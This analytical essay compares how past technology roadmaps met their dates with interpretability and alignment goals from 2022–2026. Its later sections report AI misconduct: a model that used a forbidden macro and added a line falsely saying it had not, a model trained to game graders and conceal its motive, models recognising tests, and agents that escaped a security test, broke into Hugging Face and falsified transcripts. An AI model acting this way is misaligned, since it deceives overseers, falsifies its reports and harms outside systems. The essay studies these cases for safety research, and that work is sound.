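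All three companies showed concept cars on schedule in 2000, and each got at least 70 miles per gallon. But DaimlerChrysler's would have cost about $7,500 more than its ordinary family sedan. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the programme every year concluded in 2001 that an affordable car that got 80 miles per gallon appeared out of reach. It added that no reasonable amount of funding would ensure success, because the programme lacked breakthrough ideas and talented people more than it lacked money. The Bush administration replaced the programme in January 2002, two years before the prototypes were due.

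Whether that counts as a complete failure depends on the goal. The National Academies pointed out in an earlier review that the programme's success "can be defined in many ways", and the fuel target was worded as "up to", which allowed for a car that fell short. Elsewhere, the National Academies praised the use of new lightweight materials in ordinary cars and noted that all three companies planned to sell hybrids before the end of 2004.

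The replacement programme concentrated on fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen. In January 2003 President Bush announced a five-year, $1.2 billion Hydrogen Fuel Initiative. According to GAO's *Hydrogen Fuel Initiative* (2008), the technology was supposed to be ready by 2015 and the cars on sale by 2020. Taken literally, the goal was met, since Toyota began selling a hydrogen car in California in 2015. But the purpose was to replace petrol engines and reduce oil imports, and a 60% fall in the cost of fuel cells since 2006 was not enough to achieve that. The Department of Energy's *Progress in Hydrogen and Fuel Cells* (2020) reports just over 8,600 hydrogen cars on US roads in June 2020, or roughly one vehicle in 30,000.

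### The Fifth Generation computer

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years. The public heard about a computer that would think, talk and obey spoken commands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The formal target was narrower. It was a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, according to the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa, whose account Kahaner (1993) relays in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The ministry paid the project's full cost of 54 billion yen, which Ishikawa (1993) converts to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

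The project ran for 11 years instead of ten and came close to its hardware targets. Its largest machine had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, and Furukawa's figures imply a top speed of around 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. But the project did not achieve its goals in artificial intelligence. By 1989 its leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances they originally expected, and its director said that the main goal was now parallel processing, in which many processors share a job. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) found that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision but thought its main failure was building hardware that could not compete commercially.

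Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames the project's format. He argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research tightly in advance, and that fixed phases and hardware deliverables kept the researchers from changing direction. The project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a more flexible process, with detailed plans for each stage written at the end of the one before. The researchers did replace their programming language when the first one proved unsuited to parallel work. But they kept to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions, and they kept building special machines for it. Warren was a leading logic programmer, which gives his criticism some weight. Shapiro (1992), who attended the project's evaluation workshop, complained that members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another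 to praise the project.

### Quantum computing

In 2002 a panel of experts drew up a roadmap for building a quantum computer, which stores information in qubits that can hold combinations of 0 and 1 but lose them easily. *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), prepared for the US government research agency ARDA, updates that roadmap. The panel wanted, by 2007, operations precise enough and error correction good enough to judge reliably whether much larger machines were possible and, by 2012, a machine too complex for ordinary computers to simulate. The panel described meeting these targets as "a desired outcome, not a prediction", though it thought they were attainable if the field kept its momentum.

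Quantum Benchmark Zoo, a website that compares companies' roadmaps, lists Google as outperforming ordinary computers in 2019 and achieving error correction that improves with size in 2023. The 2012 goal therefore took about 17 years instead of ten, a slip ratio of 1.7, although programmers later found ways to do Google's 2019 task on ordinary computers. If the 2023 result is what the panel wanted by 2007, that step took 21 years instead of five, a ratio of 4.2. In that case, a tech tree based on the roadmap would have had the two steps in the wrong order, even without dates.

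Companies have done better with shorter steps. In 2020 IBM scheduled processors with 127 qubits for 2021, 433 for 2022 and 1,121 for 2023, and it announced each one on time. But adding unreliable qubits doesn't necessarily make a processor more useful, and IBM's later goals focus more on how many operations a machine can run before errors ruin the answer. IBM (2025) promised an error-correcting machine called Starling by 2029. In late November 2026 IBM was still aiming for that date, with a design for 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*.

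IBM's roadmap gives 7,500 operations for the company's existing line of processors in 2026 and 15,000 in 2028. Starling would have to run nearly 7,000 times as many only a year later, which depends on error correction working at a scale that nobody has tried. The existing line is on schedule or better, since IBM (2026) plans to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027, a year before the roadmap calls for 1,080. That is weak evidence about whether Starling will be ready in 2029, and the outside review that IBM is undergoing may be better evidence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme in which independent experts test whether a company can build an error-corrected machine, and IBM (2026) reports that it has reached the third stage.

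### Six conditions

Six conditions might explain why some of these programmes met their dates:

- everyone agrees on one measure of progress;
- a working method exists and only needs improving;
- trials are fast and cheap;
- there are several routes to each step;
- money is steady;
- buyers pay for each intermediate step.

The table applies them to the eight cases. The ratings are rough, and a reasonable person could disagree with several. The chip row covers only circuit size, and the quantum row covers the 2002 roadmap.

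| Programme | Agreed measure | Working method | Fast, cheap trials | Several routes | Steady money | Buyers | Result (slip ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | on time or early (0.75–1.0) |
| Human genome | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | early (0.83) |
| Solar farms | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | early (0.7) |
| 80-mpg car | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | cancelled |
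| Hydrogen car | partly | no | partly | yes | partly | no | on sale but rare |
| Fifth Generation | partly | no | no | no | yes | no | hardware close, AI missed |
| Quantum | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | no | late (1.7–4.2) |
| Fusion | yes | no | no | yes | partly | no | breakeven very late (about 4) |

Having a working method from the start is the factor that best fits the results. All three programmes that met their dates had one, and none of the other five fully did. The high-efficiency car comes closest to being an exception, because its engineers could build a car that used very little fuel but not one that people could afford. A plausible reason for the pattern is that with a working method, progress comes from many small improvements, and if one improvement fails, another can usually replace it. Without a method, progress depends on a single idea, and nobody knows how long it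 will take to find.

The roadmaps that were met also tended to be in fields where trials were fast and cheap. A sequencing laboratory could try a change to its procedure and see the effect within days, whereas fusion researchers sometimes had to wait a decade for the next machine. Chips are in between, since a test wafer takes weeks to go through a very expensive factory.

Buyers help to explain why the roadmaps for solar power and chips were met. Customers had installed more than 47 gigawatts of solar panels in the United States by 2017, and their purchases helped to pay for better factories. The carmakers lacked this demand. In 1997 the National Research Council cited a finding that low petrol prices gave American buyers little reason to care about fuel economy. Industry representatives told GAO that the hydrogen programme had left little money for fuel cells in backup generators and portable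 devices, which might have found customers sooner. A programme can do without buyers if a government is willing to fund it to the end, as with the genome project, whose unfinished data scientists used straight away and for free.

All three successful programmes had an agreed measure of progress, but so did fusion, which used breakeven. A good measure makes delays easier to see but does much less to prevent them.

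Having several routes does not distinguish the programmes that met their dates from the rest. The quantum, fusion and car programmes all had several, probably because planners pursue more than one approach when they don't know what will work. Doing so can still be wise. The quantum panel refused to pick winners, and Google later used one of the approaches on its list, superconducting circuits. The Fifth Generation project committed to logic programming and had no alternative.

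Steady funding didn't set the successful roadmaps apart either. The Fifth Generation project had secure funding for 11 years, and the laser fusion campaign that missed its 2012 deadline had a finished laser and a budget to use it. A lack of money can stop a programme, as it did with the US fusion plant, but it is much less clear that funding can produce a missing idea on schedule.

The six conditions don't explain processor speed well. In 2001 it met about as many of them as circuit size did, but the method behind it stopped working within about three years. Planners therefore need some reason to think that a method will keep working until the target is met, as well as evidence that it works now.

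### How much can eight cases prove?

Finding a condition that held in only the three programmes that met their dates tells us very little about why they succeeded. There are 56 ways to choose three programmes from eight, so a condition that held in three programmes but had nothing to do with success would have a 1 in 56 chance of matching exactly those three. With six independent conditions like that, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 10%. A good fit is even more likely if the conditions are judged after the results are known.

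The conditions also tend to occur together. A method that already works is easier to test cheaply and to sell, so eight cases can't show which condition matters most. The results also depend on which cases are included. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years without cheap trials or a proven method for producing the material or setting it off. It had a huge budget and pursued several routes at once. If it were added to the table, a working method would no longer have a perfect record, and the two conditions that look weakest would have better records.

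### Did anyone say so beforehand?

For several of these programmes, reviewers or planners wrote down which steps lacked a known solution years before the deadline. This suggests that people can sometimes tell in advance whether a method only needs improving, although it is easier to tell once somebody has improved it. If they could tell only afterwards, the condition would be useless for judging a new roadmap.

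The best example is the National Research Council's 1997 review of the car programme, which rated nine technologies on their chance of meeting the schedule and listed what each one needed. Of the four power sources it considered for a hybrid car, the committee gave only the diesel engine a high chance, and wrote that it needed "resources". It gave the fuel cell a low chance and wrote that it needed "breakthroughs". It also gave low ratings to gas turbines and Stirling engines (which run on heat from outside the cylinder). All three concept cars in 2000 used diesel engines. By 2001 the fuel cell had missed its 2000 targets by a large margin and cost about six times the 2004 target.

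The carmakers chose their technologies after this review, so the committee may have influenced the choice of diesel. Fuel cells are a fairer test, because work on them continued. Seven years before the deadline, the committee also wrote that no power source would come close to the cost target in time and that stricter emission rules could hurt the diesel. The government issued such rules in 2000. When Bush announced the hydrogen initiative in 2003, anyone judging it could have read that its central technology had needed breakthroughs six years earlier. In 2008 officials were still telling GAO that some targets required major scientific advances. One was to cut the platinum in a fuel cell by more than 80% or find a substitute.

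The quantum panel was just as frank, describing the experiments of the time as only proofs of principle and warning that the technology that finally succeeded might not have been invented yet. In fusion, government auditors wrote in 1979 that parts of the work were still basic research. JST, a Japanese government science agency, still says in its call for fusion proposals that current knowledge is insufficient to foresee whether fusion can practically supply steady power to the grid. The evidence for the Fifth Generation project is weaker because it dates from after the project ended, when Furukawa wrote that the project had to investigate many unknown technologies.

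Warnings that a step has no known solution can also be false alarms. Chipmakers passed the "Red Brick Wall" that their roadmap had placed at 100 nanometres without delay. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that proposed the genome project in 1988, recalled that its members had not been sure 99.9% accuracy was possible. The finished sequence was 99.99% accurate. Both projects needed improvements to technology that already worked, whereas fuel cells and quantum computers had never worked at close to the required cost or scale. Such a warning is a good reason to expect a delay, especially when no existing technology is close enough to improve on.

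## What has become of the goals and dates set for interpretability?

In 2022, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a well-known tech tree for interpretability that gave no dates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set a well-known target in April 2025, when he wrote that the company aimed to be able to detect most problems in AI models by 2027, but the target has no clear definition of success. As of December 2026, researchers can find some problems by looking inside some models, but nobody has shown that they can find most of them. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer make a full explanation of a model their main aim.

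### Hubinger's eight levels

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) arranged the field's problems in eight levels, from explaining single parts of a model to training away deception in a model that is hiding it. He argued that developers who can't see how training changes a model have to get its internal structure right on the first try, which people rarely manage.

Best-case transparency means explaining a part of a model that researchers choose, while worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether anything in it helps to deceive people. A best-case result can settle that question only for the chosen component. To rule out deception in the whole model, researchers have to show that no component helps to deceive, and that deception doesn't arise when several components interact. Explaining 99% of the components perfectly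 would not be enough, because the deception could be in the other 1%.

The tree also separates inspecting a finished model from guiding its training. Guiding training is harder, because training tends to exploit any flaw in the tools. In Hubinger's example, developers train a model that cares about gold coins until their tool no longer detects that interest. They may have removed the interest or taught the model to represent it in a form that the tool misses. A tool is "robust to training" if it keeps giving correct answers under this pressure.

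Hubinger calls a model deceptive only if it understands something about its own training and plays along to look safe, so a model that merely tells lies does not qualify.

| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Explain most of the important parts of a finished model |
| 2. Best-case training process | Explain most of the main changes during training and what caused them |
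| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Use their tools to train a chosen part of a model without fooling the tools |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not hiding it |
| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Watch such a property develop and find out why |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, non-deceptive models | Reliably train such a property in or out |
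| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Detect deception in a model that is trying to evade their tools |
| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive models | Train that deception away |

Most levels depend on earlier ones. Level 2 requires level 1 because researchers can't explain how a model changed during training unless they can explain it at a given moment. Hubinger expected level 3 to require level 2, because only someone who understands a training step can tell whether it made the model more readable or just exploited a flaw in the interpretability tool. He thought the easiest way to reach level 4 would be to use level 3 to train a model to be readable everywhere, and then search it.

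Deceptive models come last because they are the hardest adversary. At level 6, the tools have to withstand gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's numbers in small, local steps that researchers can in principle follow. At levels 7 and 8, they have to withstand the model itself, which may be as clever as its inspectors. It may not need to know how their tools work, since it could behave well until something very unusual happened and leave almost nothing to detect before then. Hubinger acknowledged an argument for the opposite order, since gradient descent acts directly on the model's internals and usually has far more computing power behind it.

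Levels 4 and 5 are hard to use without a way to detect deception, because researchers would not know whether a given model is the kind their tools work on. Level 6 could avoid this problem through what Hubinger calls precursor checking. Developers would train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before any deception develops. This fails if a model can become deceptive by some other path. Even so, Hubinger described level 6 as the tipping point at which he would start to believe that solving alignment was solidly within reach.

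### A tree without dates cannot be late

Nobody can say that Hubinger's tree is behind schedule, and it is hard to show that its order is wrong. Hubinger expected researchers to solve parts of different levels in different orders, so a partial result at level 4 before anyone has finished level 3 would not show that the tree's order is wrong.

His most testable claim concerns level 1. Apart from scale, he saw no obstacle there that researchers had not already dealt with on small pieces of models, and he thought adding more researchers could be enough for individual important models. Four and a half years later, the field is much larger, but nobody has published a robust explanation of most of the important parts of a leading language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), a long paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind,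 MIT and elsewhere, describes many problems that were still unsolved.

The tree also makes no allowance for losing a level when the models change, as they keep doing. Researchers worked mainly on image models until about 2020 and then had to develop new mathematics and software for language models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about the latest results on open models. Outsiders don't know whether the methods work on company models whose designs are secret, and a switch to a very different design might make some of the methods useless. On this view, researchers could reach level 1 for one generation of models and lose it with the next.

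### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like a medical scan. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

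Amodei's goal was set for 2027, his bet was for some time before 2030 to 2035, and the capability date was 2026 or 2027. He described this as a race and worried that interpretability would lose it. The goal gave the field 32 months from the essay to the end of 2027, while the outer limits of the bet were 5–10 years, or 60 to 120 months. If the goal and the bet describe the same achievement, as the similar wording suggests, those limits allowed for a slip ratio of 1.9 to 3.8.

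Nearly every word of the goal is open to interpretation:

- "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, less than four weeks after 5 December 2026, or the end of it, almost 13 months after.
- "Model problems" has no list attached. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei hoped that a scan would reveal tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards.
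- "Most" is a share of an unknown total, since nobody knows how many problems a real model has.
- "Reliably" comes with no detection rate and no limit on false alarms.

Anthropic had already tried one way to measure this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a problem and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. A fair test of the 2027 goal could plant, say, 50 different problems in copies of a current model and mix in clean copies. Auditors would meet the goal if they found more than half of the problems in at least nine attempts out of ten, rarely accused a clean copy, and did much better with interpretability tools than without them. On a looser reading, Anthropic could claim success if interpretability had helped explain most of the problems its staff noticed before a release. That test would leave out the problems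 nobody noticed, which matter most for safety.

### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

Much of the optimism in Amodei's essay came from sparse autoencoders. Researchers had found that many individual neurons, the basic units of a model, responded to a jumble of unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model packs more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It rewrites the model's internal activity at one point as a sum,

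activity ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature and each *f* is the strength of that feature at the moment. Training pushes the sum to match the original activity while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. If it works, a researcher can read off the few active features as concepts.

In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a very small, one-layer language model. Anthropic announced that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. Reviewers of the American car programme had made a similar judgement about the diesel engine. In May 2024, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Its researchers could turn these features up or down, and produced a version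 of the model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3%.

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher and one of Sharkey's co-authors, wrote down ten predictions about that paper 16 days before it came out, each with a probability. They ranged from features that looked meaningful to a human reader, which he thought almost certain, to practical feats such as removing a harmful behaviour as well as ordinary retraining could. By his own scoring, the three outcomes he had given more than a 50% chance happened, and the other seven did not.

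Casper also scored the paper against his expectations. It earned 1 − *p* for each thing it achieved and lost *p* for each thing it did not, where *p* was the probability he had given of achieving it. The total was −0.74, which is the number of successes (3) minus the number he expected (3.74). One paper is a small sample, and a team may leave out something it could have done. Still, hardly anyone else in the field has published probabilities beforehand and scored them afterwards, and most of the predictions that failed were about whether the method was useful for anything.

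In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, estimated that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it would usually make the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made this loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the autoencoders could still be useful tools.

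In March 2025 Nanda's team reported a test of whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. They trained detectors on one collection of requests and tested them on others, including "jailbreaks", which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The simplest detector, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the raw activity and needs no autoencoder. It was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

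The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders and cut back its own research on them. The test was fair, because the autoencoders were supposed to isolate concepts like harmful intent, though one task can't show that a tool is useless. A month later, Amodei's essay described the autoencoders as part of a run of breakthroughs, and researchers at Anthropic still called them valuable in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

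Probes have continued to do well. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire found that the probes need little enough compute to run in real time. But a probe finds only what its makers trained it to find, so it can't replace a scan for unknown problems.

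In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of models to problems directly blocking the safe development of advanced AI, choosing those it was comparatively well suited to solve. It planned to measure its progress by experiment. Whether or not the change was wise, the more ambitious goal is unlikely to be reached sooner now that the team has set it aside.

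### Turning internal activity into text

The most promising new tool of 2026 describes a model's internal activity in ordinary English instead of breaking it into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Hubinger, trained models to write these descriptions.

1. The researchers run the target model on some text and record its activity at one layer, which is a long list of numbers.
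2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives those numbers and writes a few paragraphs of explanation.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original numbers from it.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activity. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

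The training doesn't reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some explanations turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The two copies could in principle also develop a private code inside normal-looking English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the explanations' ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

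Anthropic used the tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. In another case, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

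Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports how often Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognising a test without saying so, which would make its good behaviour less informative. The signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations. These figures are better for comparing situations than for measuring how often a model recognises a test. In one evaluation, the tool found fewer signs than the model had openly written down, because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

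The audit result is the most relevant to the 2027 goal. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit 47 supposed biases of the automatic graders used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

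That is at least a fourfold improvement, but detection is still far from reliable. If repeated audits were independent, it would take 19 to 24 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. They are probably not independent, since a tool that misses something once is likely to miss it again. The graders also knew the answer, whereas a real auditor with 20 reports, of which two or three were correct, would have to work out which to believe. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. A version trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motive.

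The explanations contain many false statements and are more trustworthy about themes than details. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean royal records might name a source that the passage never mentions. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the passage, but they have no similar check on claims about a model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur and confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every point it reads, which rules out using it to monitor a whole training run.

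### Are single neurons readable after all?

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers reported that the case for sparse autoencoders was partly based on a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that most neurons can be understood without being decomposed. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these directions had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and researchers did not yet understand 2% to 4%.

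In the 2023 study of the one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Much of the apparent jumble came from neurons branching out from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In image models, design changes made for other reasons raised the share of easily readable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99% or more. So changes to models can make interpretability easier as well as harder. The 90% figure is rough because it depends on how much weak activity to count and what qualifies as one job.

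Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron helped to produce the word "John" in two otherwise unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

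Neurons have had mixed results in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

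Reading one neuron is also much easier than explaining a whole model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that keeping only the 7.8% of neurons that were most active at each step in part of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. That suggests an explanation could ignore most neurons most of the time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed at each step fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model therefore has many more active parts to explain, even if each is readable.

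The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. These findings are only weeks old, and most come from open models. If they also hold for the leading models, Hubinger's view that scale was the main obstacle at level 1 will seem much more plausible than it did a year ago.

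### Anthropic changes direction

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had also shifted its priorities over the past year. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved more tractable, and some of Anthropic's working monitors rely on them. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

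That is close to an official progress report on the 2027 goal, although Lindsey was writing about priorities, not assessing whether the goal would be met. If interpretability could already reliably detect most model problems, it could serve as a primary defence.

Demand for such tools has grown faster than their reliability. Lindsey says one reason for the change is the need to investigate misbehaviour, since AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

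*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, although the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity, and by the time of the investigation nobody could even query the model. Henry attributes this partly to immature tools, quoting the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. The model was OpenAI's, so the episode doesn't count against Anthropic's goal, but investigators in an important real case did without interpretability.

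### Which levels have researchers reached?

The next table maps the evidence onto Hubinger's tree. The ratings are judgements, and he warned that no level would be simply solved or unsolved.

| Level | Closest result by December 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of neurons, features and internal activity | partly reached |
| 2 | Faulty training data behind the language switching | isolated cases |
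| 3 | None | no convincing demonstration |
| 4 | Audits of models with planted problems | early attempts |
| 5 and 6 | None | no convincing demonstration |
| 7 and 8 | None | no convincing demonstration |

Level 1 requires a robust understanding of most of the important parts of most models. If Cammarata's figures are right, researchers can now identify the main function of most neurons in some models. They have explained how the parts work together only for particular behaviours, such as planning a rhyme.

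The language-switching case is a success at level 2 because researchers worked back from a model's internal activity to the cause in its training data. Hubinger had earlier pointed to the discovery that language models suddenly learn, at one point in training, to continue repeated patterns. But his standard was to cover most of the main changes in training, and these two cases cover very few of them.

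Level 3 matters more than its position suggests, because levels 6 and 8 also need tools that keep working when a model is trained against them. The garbled explanations are a small warning that a score can improve while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse, although they came from training the tool rather than the model under study. If developers trained a model to produce reassuring explanations, it might learn to produce them without being safe.

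The audits belong at level 4 because the auditors had to search a whole model for something unknown. They fall well short of meeting that level, since a 15% success rate on one planted problem can't show that a model has no others. The variant of Haiku 3.5 concealed its motive only because researchers had trained it to, and it wasn't trying to evade the auditors' tools, so the result provides little evidence about level 7. The Mythos Preview case comes closer, because the tool revealed unwritten reasoning about how to mislead a grader, but one success doesn't show how many such cases the tool missed.

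Amodei's goal falls between levels 4 and 7. It is easier than level 4 in one respect, because it requires detecting most problems rather than guaranteeing something about every part of the model. But he wanted to catch deception and power-seeking, and a capable model might hide those, in which case catching them would require level 7. Even on the easier reading, Anthropic has until the end of 2027 to go from 15% on one planted problem to reliably detecting most kinds of problem in models far more capable than Haiku 3.5.

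## What has become of the goals and dates set for oversight and alignment?

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main problems of controlling AI smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible ten months later. Anthropic set eight dated safety goals in February 2026. By late October it had met four and retired the one on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Researchers have had some success in helping weaker judges supervise stronger models, but none of their methods is reliable. Developers already check models by reading what the models write as they reason, but this check is becoming less informative.

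### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by July 2027. It calls the goal "incredibly ambitious" and does not promise success, so the date was a target, not a forecast. OpenAI also believed superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

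The plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems. Researchers would first develop a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge. They would then check the trained model by automating the search for problems in its behaviour and internals. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether these checks caught them. None of these steps had its own date, so an outsider could not have told halfway through whether the work was on schedule.

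OpenAI did define success, as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community. This standard is demanding, but it is hard to say exactly when a community has been convinced. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs". Reviewers of the American car programme had used the same word in 1997 about the fuel cell, which later missed its targets.

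OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be spent over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that, according to six people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant the same amount each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

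The team's best-known result was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Nobody can yet study people supervising a superintelligence, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong, and tested whether GPT-4 would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. With the best method, GPT-4 typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was encouraging because it clearly beat its teacher, but it still fell well short of its usual performance. The researchers wrote that people would need to understand when and why such methods work before trusting them in high-stakes settings.

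In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so staff to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theory about future ones. Fortune (2024) counted eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

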